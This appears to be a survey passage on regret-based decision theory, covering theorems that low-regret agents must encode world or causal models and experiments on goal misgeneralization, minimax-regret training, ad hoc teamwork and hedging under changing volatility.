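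Low regret in a couple of environments doesn't require a model. Policy D, which commits to a route after one day, has low regret in both E1 and E2, but it remembers only whether the bridge yielded a reward on day 1. The recent theorems therefore assume low regret over a much larger family of tasks. In most of their proofs, a tester makes the agent choose between options whose merits depend on an unknown probability, changes the terms step by step, and notes where the agent's choice switches.

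### A causal model from choices after interventions

Richens and Everitt, who define adaptation as low regret after a change, assume that the agent knows what has changed. Adapting to a known change is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so any knowledge that the easier task requires is also necessary for the harder one. Apart from the restriction to decisions that don't influence the environment, their main assumptions are these:

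- The agent's regret is at most δ after every local intervention on the environment's variables and after every random mixture of such interventions.
- No single decision is best in every possible state of the environment. If the road paid 12 a day, the courier would always take it, and the choice would reveal nothing about the bridge.
- The tester knows the reward function and which variables exist, but not how they affect one another.

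Suppose a high river often closes the courier's bridge. Each morning the courier picks a route without seeing the river or the bridge, and earns 10 for taking the bridge if it is open, 0 if it is closed, and 8 for taking the road. A tester wants to find out from the courier's choices alone how often the bridge is open when the river is high, which is 40% of the time.

The tester sets up a lottery. With probability q, someone opens a sluice that makes the river high, and nobody touches the bridge. Otherwise, engineers keep the bridge open whatever the river does. The courier knows q but not the result of the draw. Taking the bridge then earns an average of

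$$10\,(0.4q + 1 - q) = 10 - 6q$$

This is more than 8 if q is below 1/3, so a courier with no regret takes the bridge for smaller values of q and the road for larger ones. If p is the unknown probability, the switch happens where 10 − 10(1 − p)q = 8, which gives p = 1 − 0.2/q. A tester who sees the courier switch at q = 1/3 can work out that p is 0.4.

The tester can then repeat the procedure with a low river, this time using engineers who keep the bridge closed. If the answer is 0.9, setting the river's height changes the chance that the bridge is open, so the river must affect the bridge. The general proof works backwards in this way, from the variables that directly determine the reward to their causes. It recovers the causal graph, which shows what affects what, and the probabilities.

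An agent with some regret may switch at the wrong point. If the courier's regret can be as high as 0.5 a day, the switch may come anywhere between q = 0.25 and q = 0.42, and the tester's estimate of p may be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.52. If regret can be no higher than 0.05 a day, the estimate must lie between about 0.385 and 0.415. Richens and Everitt prove that the error is proportional to δ when δ is small. The recovered graph may omit weak causal links but never includes false ones.

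The theorem holds for "almost all" environments because it fails in some finely balanced ones. For example, a variable might change how widely the reward varies without changing its average. An agent that decides by expected reward would not respond to that variable, so the agent's choices could not reveal it.

Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that anyone with an approximate causal model can compute decisions whose regret is proportional to the model's error. This holds for any reward function on the same variables. It also holds for interventions that change what a variable depends on, which are more complicated than the local interventions in the original assumption. An agent with low regret after local interventions therefore has enough information to handle some more complicated ones.

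Richens and Everitt tested the recovery method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with one yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. Such an environment could represent a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a painkiller to patients who may have either of two diseases. They randomized the probabilities, the reward function and the direction of causation. To simulate an agent with limited regret, they computed the best decision and replaced it with a random choice whenever the worse option was within the regret bound.

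When the bound was 30% of the difference in expected reward between the two decisions, the method still found the right causal direction in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. So the method tolerates fairly large errors, at least with two variables. However, the simulated agents' choices came directly from the true environment, not from learning. The experiment therefore shows that choices with low regret reveal causal structure, but not how a trained agent would come to make them.

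### World models from either-or goals

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goal instead. They assume that the agent observes the environment fully and that the environment has finitely many states and constant transition probabilities. They also assume that the environment is "communicating", meaning the agent can get from any state to any other.

A goal here is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state eventually or at the next step. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. Goals can offer alternatives, for instance "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault". The agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best policy succeeds half the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 45% of the time.

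To see how such an agent reveals a probability, suppose the bridge is open on a random half of all days. The tester gives the courier this goal: "Either leave by the north gate today and then find the bridge open on at most k of your next 25 attempts, or leave by the south gate and then find it open on more than k of them." The courier can't influence how often the bridge is open, so the choice of gate shows which outcome the courier expects.

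For k = 11, the chance of at most 11 open days is about 34.5%, and the chance of more is 65.5%. Leaving by the north gate would achieve only 53% of the best possible chance, so a courier with δ = 0.1 must use the south gate. For k = 13 the odds are reversed, and the courier must use the north gate. For k = 12 the two outcomes are equally likely. The switch therefore comes at 12 or 13, and dividing by 25 gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52. Each of the 25 attempts counts as two sub-goals, one for trying the bridge and one for the result, and the choice of gate adds one more, for a depth of 51.

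The general bound comes from limiting how far the switch can be from the average count. If an agent switches at k, the chance of a count of k or more must be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), which is 47.4% for δ = 0.1, and the same is true of a count of k or less. By a standard inequality (Chebyshev's one-sided inequality), a count that is t standard deviations or more above the average has a probability of at most 1/(1 + t²), and likewise below it. So the switch must be within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of the average. Converted to a probability and expressed in terms of depth, this becomes

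$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where P is the true probability of the transition and $\hat P$ is the estimate. For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105. The bound is cautious, since the actual error in the courier's case is 0.02.

Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may do only a tenth as well as the best policy, has the same bound of 0.105 at a depth of 451. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent must have an accurate model to pursue long sequences of goals even moderately well.

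### Rare transitions

The bound is much less informative about rare events. Suppose the courier has a 0.001 chance of losing the load in the river on each crossing. With the same depth and failure rate, the error can be as large as 0.0067, more than six times the probability. The depth must be about 2,200 for the bound to fall to 0.001.

In the either-or goals with 25 attempts, the most likely number of lost loads is zero, so an optimal courier always bets on the smaller count. The answers are the same for any probability of loss below about 2.7%, including zero, so a courier could answer every question perfectly without knowing that the danger exists. Over 1,000 crossings, however, the chance of losing at least one load is 63%.

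Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They find it intuitive that an agent that sometimes fails or has a limited horizon needs to model only the more common transitions. Such an agent may not model rare transitions, which is a problem for robustness because the events people worry about most are often rare.

### Agents with only immediate goals

Richens and colleagues also prove a theorem about "myopic" agents, whose goals must be met immediately after their first action. Even a perfect policy for all such goals does not let us bound any individual transition probability.

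The proof considers environments in which every action has the same effects. If the bridge and the road both get the courier across the river with probability p, either choice is optimal whatever p is, so the choice can't reveal p. When the actions have different effects, a choice may show that one is at least as likely to succeed as the other, but each probability on its own could still be anything from 0 to 1.

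This is consistent with the result of Richens and Everitt, even though their agent makes only a single decision. Their agent must also respond to every mixture of interventions, and the known mixing probabilities provide a standard for measuring the unknown probabilities. In the either-or goals, counting successes over many attempts serves the same purpose. A one-step horizon is too short only if the tasks include no such standard.

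### Reading the model out of trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behavior, using ten agents for each amount of training. They then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. The table shows the average error in these estimates.

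| Training steps | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Greater depth improved the estimates much more for well-trained agents. It made little difference for agents trained for only 500 steps, probably because the method was accurately recovering their beliefs, which were wrong.

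Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's assumption about failure rates. The method still worked well when the agent's average regret was low, which suggests the worst-case assumption is stronger than necessary.

But the agents were model-based, meaning that each learned transition probabilities from its training data and planned with them. The experiment therefore shows that an outsider can recover a model from an agent's choices when the agent is known to have one. It does not test the more controversial part of the claim, that agents designed without a model acquire one as their regret falls.

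### Average regret and betting

*What Capable Agents Must Know* proves a similar theorem for agents whose regret is low only on average, and it allows them to choose at random. The proof treats each either-or goal as a bet. Suppose one side of the bet wins with probability 1/2 + m and the other with probability 1/2 − m, where m is the margin. An agent that picks the worse side with probability w wins with probability 1/2 + m − 2mw. As a share of the best possible chance, its regret is

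$$\delta = \frac{2mw}{\tfrac12 + m} = w\cdot\frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

With a margin of 0.25, the better side wins 75% of the time, and the fraction on the right is 2/3. An agent with a regret of at most 0.05 can then pick the worse side with a probability of at most 7.5%. With a margin of 0.01, always picking the worse side has a regret of only about 0.039, so an agent can do this and stay within the same limit. A regret limit of 0.05 places no restriction on bets whose better side wins less than about 51.3% of the time.

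Applied to the either-or goals with N attempts, the lemma gives a bound on the average error across all transitions. Ignoring a term that shrinks like 1/N, the bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+2\gamma}{1-2\gamma}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt N} \;+\; \bar\delta\,\frac{1+2\gamma}{4\gamma}$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average regret and γ is any margin between 0 and 1/2. With an average regret of 0.05, 10,000 attempts and γ = 0.25, this comes to about 0.09.

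Unlike the worst-case bound, this one does not vanish as the number of attempts grows, because its second term is larger than the average regret for every value of γ. This makes sense, since an average regret of 5% is compatible with total failure on 5% of the goals. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and an agent could be completely wrong about 100 of them with an average error of only 0.05. Those 100 could include the most dangerous combinations, and a low average would not reveal it.

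### When the agent sees only part of the environment

If an agent can't see the whole state, its choices may not reveal the environment's hidden workings, because different workings can produce the same observations. *What Capable Agents Must Know* therefore addresses only whether the agent can predict its observations. A test is a fixed sequence of actions and a possible result, such as "take the bridge three days in a row and find it open each time". The agent bets for or against the result.

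By the betting lemma, an agent with low average regret must usually pick the better side when the margin is large. If half of all bets have a margin of at least 0.25 and the average regret is 0.05, the agent picks the worse side in at most 15% of those bets.

However, an agent can bet well without knowing the probabilities. Suppose a hidden coin toss decides, before day 1, whether a bridge will be permanently open or permanently closed. The chance that it will be open is 60% in one town and 90% in another. Every bet has the same best answer in both towns, so we can't tell from even a perfect bettor's choices which town the bettor is in.

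The remedy is to let the agent choose between betting on the result and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. An agent that prefers the bet to a 55% lottery but not to a 65% lottery must think the result has a probability of about 60%. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of $\bar\delta$, the average squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most

$$2\bar\delta + \frac{1}{4K^2}$$

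For ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, this gives a typical error of up to 0.15. Even with no regret, the error would be up to 0.05, because the lotteries are 10 percentage points apart.

Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, show that in a partly observed environment, an agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a model that predicts its observations. They assume that the environment resets after each episode, so that a tester can recreate the same history and question the agent repeatedly. The reset need not be exact. Accepting situations in which the agent's beliefs are roughly the same adds a small, bounded error and greatly reduces the number of samples required. The result applies only to optimal agents, not to ones that are merely good.

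### What memory must keep

Low regret can also force an agent to remember things. Suppose two mornings look identical to the courier, but given the past few weeks, the bridge has a 75% chance of being open on one and a 25% chance on the other. If the courier's memory is in the same state on both mornings, it bets on an open bridge with the same probability each time. Its probabilities of betting on the less likely outcome on the two mornings therefore add up to 1. By the betting lemma, its average regret on the two bets is at least 1/3.

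*What Capable Agents Must Know* turns this into a general limit. For example, an agent whose average regret on such pairs of bets is 0.05 can confuse the two histories in at most 15% of cases.

In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study agents that must work out which environment they are in. In the theorems of Richens and his co-authors, the agent knows its goal or which change has occurred. Yamin and colleagues note that Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extended the causal theorem to sequential decisions, in which the agent's actions affect the environment, but that extension also gives the agent this information.

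They consider two environments in which every good policy is likely to reach the same state, where the right actions in one environment are wrong in the other. Let ρ be the minimum chance of reaching that state, T the latest step at which the agent arrives, g the minimum loss from a wrong action, and γ the discount factor. If the agent's total discounted value is within ε of optimal in both environments, and

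$$\varepsilon < \tfrac12\,\rho\,\gamma^T g$$

then its memory on arrival can't have the same distribution in the two environments.

For example, a courier might pass a sign showing whether the bridge is open and reach a fork ten steps later, when the sign is out of sight. A wrong turn loses at least 2. If the courier always reaches the fork and γ is 0.99, the condition requires ε to be below about 0.9. For ε = 0.1, the two distributions of memory states must differ by at least 0.89, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

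The condition can hold only if evidence arrives before the decision. In the original problem, which has no sign, the courier's memory on day 1 is the same in E1 and E2, so no policy can come that close to optimal in both.

The courier also has to remember very little. A single word, "open" or "closed", is enough at the fork, without any information about why bridges close or how long they stay closed. Yamin and colleagues show that a tester can approximately decode the effects of actions from an agent's memory, but only if the memory also contains enough information to estimate the values of many additional one-step goals. Low regret on the original goals does not guarantee that it does.

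### How much a single goal reveals

These theorems need many goals or many changes because the best policy for one goal contains little information about the environment, as a counting argument shows. Suppose an agent sees the whole state, its rewards depend only on the state, and a tester initially regards all possible transition probabilities as equally likely. Swapping the labels of two actions in one state produces an equally likely environment, whose best policy has those two actions swapped in that state. Every policy is therefore best in an equal share of environments, apart from rare ties.

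With S states and A actions, there are $A^S$ policies that assign one action to each state, so learning which one is optimal provides S log₂ A bits of information. For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits. Describing the environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities, so the optimal policy provides an average of about one fortieth of a bit per probability. This is the same for any reward function that distinguishes between states.

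An agent could thus have zero regret on an ordinary task and still reveal almost nothing about the environment except which action is best in each state.

### From a model to new situations

Within a fixed environment, the theorems show that low regret on a fairly small set of tasks can guarantee that the agent's policy contains information relevant to a much larger set. With 25 attempts, the proof by Richens and colleagues needs only about 25 either-or goals for each transition, but a planner could use the resulting model to pursue any other goal in that environment, as long as the model is accurate enough for that goal.

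An agent may still be unable to use the information its policy contains. A courier could follow a lookup table that lists the right gate for each value of k. Anyone who studies the table can work out that the bridge is open about half the time, so in the theorem's sense the courier's policy contains that fact. But the table doesn't help the courier tell a customer how many days to allow for five crossings. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

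A model that is good enough for new goals may be inadequate for a changed environment. Suppose the sign at the depot always correctly shows whether the bridge is open. A perfect table of transition probabilities predicts that the sign and the bridge will match tomorrow, but it does not show whether repainting the sign would affect the bridge. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. The causal theorem does show that an agent has this knowledge, but only by assuming that the agent already has low regret after a very large set of changes to its environment.

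An agent that knows the effects of all its actions may still not know what would have happened if it had acted differently. *What Capable Agents Must Know* gives an example that works like a machine with two buttons, each of which gives a reward half the time. In one version, a hidden coin toss decides whether both buttons give a reward or neither does. In another, the toss decides which of the two does. If an agent presses one button and gets a reward, the other button would also have given one in the first version but not in the second. An agent can have low regret without knowing which version it is in, because regret compares expected rewards, and each button has the same expected reward in both versions.

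More generally, an agent need not learn distinctions that its tasks never test. *What Capable Agents Must Know* proves that two agents must have equivalent memories if both have vanishing regret on the same tests and neither remembers more than the tests require. This equivalence is guaranteed only on the histories that the tests include. Policies C and D are an example, since only a change like the bridge's closure in E3 separates them. The theorem on either-or goals assumes fixed transition probabilities, which excludes such changes unless the state includes something that signals them, such as the date.

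Traps cause a more serious problem. The either-or goals work because the agent can always return and try again, so only the transition being tested affects its chance of success. Suppose instead that each crossing has a 40% chance of wrecking the van for good. The tester asks the courier to choose between having no wrecks in 25 crossings and having at least one. Both options require 25 attempts, and a wreck prevents any further attempts, so the second option can succeed only if the van is wrecked on the 25th crossing. The first option is 1.5 times as likely to succeed, so an optimal courier chooses it. The courier would make the same choice if the bridge were perfectly safe, so a tester using this method would wrongly conclude that wrecks almost never happen.

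The betting results for partly observed environments allow traps, because a bet on whether the bridge will hold requires no second attempt. They can show that an agent knows about the danger, but only if that bet is included.

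## Experiments on low-regret policies in changed conditions

The theorems about world models assume an agent that already has low regret on a large family of tasks. Developers have to train such an agent on the situations available to them, then use it in situations that were rare or absent in training. How well the agent does there depends largely on whether those situations belonged to the set over which the developers tried to keep regret low.

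### A mouse that learns the wrong goal

If two goals call for the same behavior in nearly every training situation, an agent may learn either one. If it learns the unintended one, it can competently pursue that goal in new situations. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied goal misgeneralization with a simulated mouse in a maze of 13 by 13 squares. The mouse earns a reward of up to 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, and less the longer it takes. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner, so going to that corner works as well as going to the cheese. In the test mazes the cheese can be anywhere.

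Training for the highest average reward may not separate the two goals. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, because no maze gives a reward above 1. Real training never finds the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 of it, it may produce this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if the share of atypical mazes is no larger than the training's margin of error, some policy within that margin pursues the wrong goal perfectly in the test mazes.

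Worst-case regret doesn't depend on how common a maze is. The corner-seeking mouse has a worst-case regret of nearly 1 even if only one maze in a million has the cheese close by but not in the corner. The mouse sees the whole maze, so a single policy could be optimal in every maze, and the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. By the same inequality as for the dikes, a policy with a worst-case regret of at most ε is within ε of the best possible result for any mixture of mazes.

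Conversely, a policy within ε of the best possible result under every mixture has a worst-case regret of at most ε. So for an agent that sees everything relevant, low worst-case regret is equivalent to robustness to any change in how often the listed environments occur. This equivalence is the most direct theoretical support for the view that low regret is robustness.

### What the training methods achieved

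Nobody can compute the minimax-regret policy for all these mazes directly, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared three practical training methods:

- **Domain randomization** draws mazes at random from the training supply.
- **Robust prioritized level replay** draws mazes from the same supply, stores those with the highest estimated regret, and trains the mouse only on the stored ones.
- **ACCEL** also makes small random edits to the stored mazes and keeps the results if their estimated regret is high.

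The researchers varied the share of atypical mazes in the supply from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and added two more tasks. In one, the cheese usually sits on a dish, but in the test mazes the cheese and the dish are in different places. In the other, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Training mazes mostly have 3 keys and 10 chests, so it makes sense to collect every key, whereas test mazes have 10 keys and only 3 chests.

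Domain randomization produced mice that pursued the wrong goal until atypical mazes made up about 10% of the supply in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods generalized correctly at 1%. The strongest combination, ACCEL with exact regrets, performed well in all three tasks at every nonzero share of atypical mazes tested.

Each of the other combinations failed below a certain threshold, partly because the theorem assumes an adversary that can find the worst maze in the set, while these methods have to come across it. Prioritized replay can store a maze only after drawing it from the supply. When the supply contained no atypical mazes, ACCEL could still prevent the failure, but only if its edits were allowed to create them.

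A program solved each maze to give exact regrets, but this is rarely possible outside such simple tasks, so regret usually has to be estimated. The experiments also used an estimate that subtracts the mouse's recent score from the highest score it had ever achieved in that maze. If the mouse has always scored 0.2 where 0.9 is possible, the estimate is zero, but the true regret is 0.7. In the key task, the mouse seldom got high scores by chance in atypical mazes, because chests were so rare there. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomization. A developer who relied on the estimate could have seen low regret in mazes where the mouse was failing.

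The theorem applied to all the test mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in atypical mazes, though they acknowledge that designers may misspecify it there. A designer who never considered mazes with the cheese away from the corner might have rewarded reaching the corner, and low regret on that reward would not have made the policy seek the cheese.

### When the worst regret cannot fall

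The proof about the mouse depends on the mouse seeing the whole maze. If an agent can't tell two environments apart, some regret may be unavoidable. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) showed that minimax-regret training can stop improving the agent in such cases.

Their introductory example combines ordinary mazes with T-shaped ones. In a T-maze the goal is at the left or right end, and the agent can't see which. It earns 1 for reaching the correct end and −1 for the other. The best it can do is guess, which earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1. In an ordinary maze the reward is 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so regret never exceeds 0.9. An adversary that chooses mazes to maximize regret will present T-mazes forever, although the agent has nothing left to learn from them. The agent may therefore never learn to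 solve an ordinary maze, even though its worst-case regret is as small as possible.

Similarly, a courier who always refused a separate, clearly marked delivery worth 5 would still satisfy minimax regret, because finding out about the bridge makes a worst-case regret of about 8 unavoidable.

Another of their tasks shows how bad such a policy can be. An agent chooses among 64 levers and earns 1 for the correct one and −1 for any other. In some rounds it sees which lever is correct, while in others the answer is hidden and the rewards and penalties are ten times as large. Guessing in a hidden round earns an average of −9.7, compared with 10 for a policy that happens to pull the right lever, so the regret is 19.7. In a visible round, even an agent that pulls a wrong lever has a regret of only 2. Minimax regret therefore places no restriction on what the agent does when it can see the answer.

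Beukman and colleagues trained an agent on this task using prioritized replay with exact regrets. The agent trained almost entirely on rounds where the answer was hidden, and did little better than chance when the answer was visible.

They also trained four simulated robots. Some training environments required the robot to walk forward despite disturbances to its movements. Others required one arbitrary action that the robot could not know, with a large reward or penalty at stake. The table shows the average scores for walking without disturbances.

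| Robot | Trained on highest regret | Trained on lowest reward | Refined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

Training on the lowest-reward environments, which approximates maximin, failed just as badly. The result therefore does not support critics who prefer guaranteed outcomes, because any rule based only on the worst case can neglect the other cases.

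The refined method, ReMiDi, deals with the worst cases first and then moves on:

1. It finds a minimax-regret policy and notes which environments the adversary used.
2. It fixes the policy's behavior in every history that could arise in those environments.
3. It minimizes the worst-case regret over the remaining environments, changing only what the agent does in other histories.
4. It repeats the last two steps with the environments that are left.

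In the lever task, the agent kept guessing in hidden rounds and then learned to pull the correct lever every time in visible ones. Beukman and colleagues prove that the overall worst-case regret stays at its minimum and that no round of refinement can raise the worst-case regret over the remaining environments. In effect, the method breaks ties between policies that are equally good by the minimax regret standard. It requires knowing which histories are possible in which environments, which is often impractical.

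Beukman and colleagues designed these tasks to contain unavoidable regret. They report that stalling had not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy could do well in every environment, and partly because imprecise regret estimates kept the adversary from settling on environments where regret was unavoidable. The mouse experiments suggest that more accurate estimates are needed, but these could make stalling more common in tasks where the agent sees only part of the environment.

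Abdel Sadek and colleagues took up the problem in 2025 by extending their theorem to such tasks. A policy within ε of minimax regret is then guaranteed to be within ε + g of the best available policy after deployment, where

$$g = \min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda} G(\pi;\Lambda) \;-\; \min_{\pi} G(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})$$

Here G is expected regret, Λ is any mixture of the environments, and $\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}$ is the mixture the agent meets after training. The gap g is the unavoidable regret in the worst mixture minus the unavoidable regret in $\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}$. The lever task has a gap of 19.7 if every round after deployment has a visible answer. No policy can lose more than 2 in such a round, so the guarantee rules out no policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend fixing this with a refinement like the one from 2024.

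### Partners from outside the training set

In the maze and lever tasks, every environment was available for training, even if training neglected it. This is impossible for an agent that has to cooperate with strangers, because nobody can train it with every possible partner. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) treated each partner as a separate environment and compared several ways of choosing training partners. Under one rule, an adversary favored the partners with whom the agent earned least (maximin). Under another, it favored those with whom the agent had the highest regret. A third gave every partner equal weight.

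Their simpler task was three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players earn 4 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. The agent trained with nine fixed strategies, such as always defecting or copying the other player's last move, and with copies of itself. It then played against 512 new strategies, each of which differed from a training strategy by less than 25 percentage points in its chance of cooperating on any move.

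| Training rule | Lowest payoff, training | Worst regret, training | Average payoff, new partners | Lowest payoff, new partners | Worst regret, new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 3.00 | 9.00 | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimax regret | 2.26 | 3.79 | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Equal weights | 2.00 | 4.97 | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |

Each adversarial rule kept its own advantage with the new partners. The maximin agent mostly defects, which secures the payoff of 3 that anyone can earn against a partner who always defects. Its worst-case regret of 9 is to be expected when it meets a copy of itself, since over three rounds two defectors earn 3 each and two cooperators would earn 12 each. Villin and colleagues note that the adversary kept pairing this agent with the pure defector, so the agent never learned how to respond to cooperation.

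The second task was a cooking game in which two players with a limited view of a kitchen prepare and deliver soup. Villin and colleagues generated ten training partners with varied preferences, and ten test partners by the same procedure with a different random seed. They also used the partners that other researchers had created for Melting Pot, a public benchmark for multi-agent learning.

| Training rule | Lowest score, training | Worst regret, training | Lowest score, similar new partners | Worst regret, similar new partners | Lowest score, Melting Pot | Worst regret, Melting Pot |
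|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 225 | 266 | 66 | 266 | 225 | 118 |
| Minimax regret | 144 | 231 | 65 | 248 | 149 | 187 |
| Equal weights | 97 | 358 | 34 | 327 | 106 | 228 |

Minimax regret had the lowest worst-case regret with the training partners. With similar new partners, its lead over maximin was within the margin of error of three training runs. With the Melting Pot partners, maximin did better even on regret. Both rules beat equal weights throughout.

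This is only weak evidence that maximin is the better standard. To compute regret, Villin and colleagues had to estimate the best possible score with each partner by training a separate agent, and they suspect that these estimates were too rough. The maximin rule needed no such estimates, which is a practical advantage. Villin and colleagues also suggest that the changing mix of partners sped up learning, which would help an agent whatever standard the adversary used.

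Villin and colleagues also prove a guarantee for partners outside the training set. Suppose every new partner is within a distance ε of some training partner, where distance adds up the differences in the probabilities of all actions. Then the minimax-regret policy satisfies

$$\text{worst regret with new partners} \;<\; \text{worst regret in training} + \varepsilon\, T^2\, r_{\max}$$

where T is the number of steps and $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in a single step. The corresponding guarantee for maximin loses half as much.

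In the Prisoner's Dilemma, ε is 0.5, T is 3 and $r_{\max}$ is 5, so the added term is 22.5. But a player's total over three rounds is always between 0 and 15, so regret could not exceed 15 even without the guarantee. The measured increase in regret was only 0.56. Low regret therefore carried over to similar partners much better than the theorem guarantees, but the bound is too loose to explain why. The added term grows with T², so the bound would be even less informative for a long task like the cooking game.

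### Learning a constant too well

An environment can also change while the agent is acting in it. *Robust Control Under Stationary Ambiguity* (Mueller, Akkari and colleagues, 2026) examines an investor who decides every day how much to put into an asset. Daily returns vary randomly around an average x that the investor doesn't know. The best amount to invest is proportional to x, and if x is negative, the investor should bet against the asset.

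If x could be positive or negative, the policy with the best worst-case value never invests, which Mueller and colleagues consider too conservative. Minimax regret avoids this, but they prove that when x is fixed, a minimax-regret policy must specialize to x. As the horizon T grows, the share of days on which the policy invests noticeably more or less than the best amount for x tends to zero.

The proof has two steps. First, an investor who estimates x by the average of all past returns has low regret. The estimate's expected squared error after n days is at most σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of daily returns, and each day's regret is roughly proportional to that error. Total regret over T days therefore grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/T, or about the logarithm of T. Second, the minimax-regret policy's worst-case regret is no higher than this investor's.

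Second, every day on which the investor is noticeably wrong adds at least a fixed amount c to regret. The number of such days is at most the total regret divided by c, so it also grows only logarithmically. This step applies to any policy with sublinear regret. In this problem, a policy cannot have low regret over a long horizon with a fixed x unless it specializes.

It also penalizes an investor who discards old data to stay alert to change. An investor who averages only the last 252 days, about a year of trading, never gets a more precise estimate than a year of data allows. The table compares the two methods over years two to ten, using an approximation to the regret formula of Mueller and colleagues and the values from their example. In the right-hand column, the average return switches from about 36% a year to −16% halfway through the ten years.

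| Investor's estimate | Approximate regret if x is constant | Approximate regret if x switches |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all past returns | 1.2 | 16 |
| Average of the last 252 days | 4.5 | 6.5 |

If the set contains only constant values of x, minimax regret selects the investor who never discards anything. That investor reacts slowly after the switch. After five years of negative returns, the average over all ten years is still about +10% a year, so the investor is still buying. The most anyone could have gained in the right-hand column is about 14, so this investor would have done better never to invest.

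Mueller and colleagues numerically approximated a minimax-regret policy for constant x and tested it on the same switch. The policy specialized in the initial average and failed to adapt to the new one. It could combine the average of all past returns with an estimate that gradually discounts older ones, so its form did not require it to rely on old data.

But the weights in that combination depended only on the date, so the policy could not have reacted to a run of surprising returns. The theorem does not rule out a policy that reacts, such as using all past returns and discarding the old ones only when recent returns clearly contradict them. If x is constant, an investor with this policy would seldom discard returns by mistake and would specialize almost as well. Low regret on constant values allows this policy but gives no reason to choose it, just as low regret in E1 and E2 gave no reason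 to prefer policy C, which leaves the bridge when it closes, to policy D, which does not.

### Adding changes to the set

Defenders of regret can reply that if x may switch, the investor's set of environments should have included ones in which it does. The table supports this reply. With the right-hand column included, the worst-case regret is 16 for the slow investor and 6.5 for the investor who uses only the last year's data, so minimax regret selects the second. Adaptive regret, which measures the highest regret over any stretch of a run, would also be high for the slow investor, but only in runs that contain a switch.

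Mueller and colleagues tested how much it helps to include changes in training, but they used policies that maximize utility or minimize risk. They did not train a minimax-regret policy on changing parameters, so the experiments support the advice about the set more than the use of regret.

In their main experiments, a bank has sold a contract whose payout depends on a stock's price, and it hedges by trading the stock to offset possible losses. The right trades depend on the stock's volatility, or how much its price fluctuates. One neural network trained on simulated prices whose volatility stayed constant within each run. Another trained on simulated prices whose volatility had a 1% chance each day of changing to a new random value, so about half of its 64-day trading periods contained no change. Both networks received 64 days of prices before they began to trade. The table gives a measure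 of risk that emphasizes the largest losses, so lower is better.

| Test | Trained on constant volatility | Trained with occasional changes |
|---|---|---|
| Constant volatility, drawn at random | 10.31 | 10.33 |
| Occasional random changes | 10.19 | 10.15 |
| Case most favorable to training with changes | 16.42 | 14.94 |
| Case most favorable to training on constant volatility | 5.42 | 5.93 |

Training with changes reduced the risk by 9% in its most favorable case and raised it by 9% in its least favorable one. The two networks' average scores are nearly the same, even on simulated prices that include changes, because large changes are rare. A developer who added changes to the set but judged policies by their average would therefore hardly have noticed the difference. Worst-case regret counts a rare change as fully as a common one once the set includes it, as it did with the rare mazes.

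The designer still has to decide how often changes occur in training. When Mueller and colleagues made them very rare, the network behaved almost as if volatility were constant. When they made them very frequent, it did poorly whether or not volatility changed. If volatility takes a new random value every day, past prices contain no information about tomorrow's. The courier had the same problem with a list of every possible calendar of bridge closures. Many intermediate rates worked well, so the designer needs only a rough idea of how often to expect a change.

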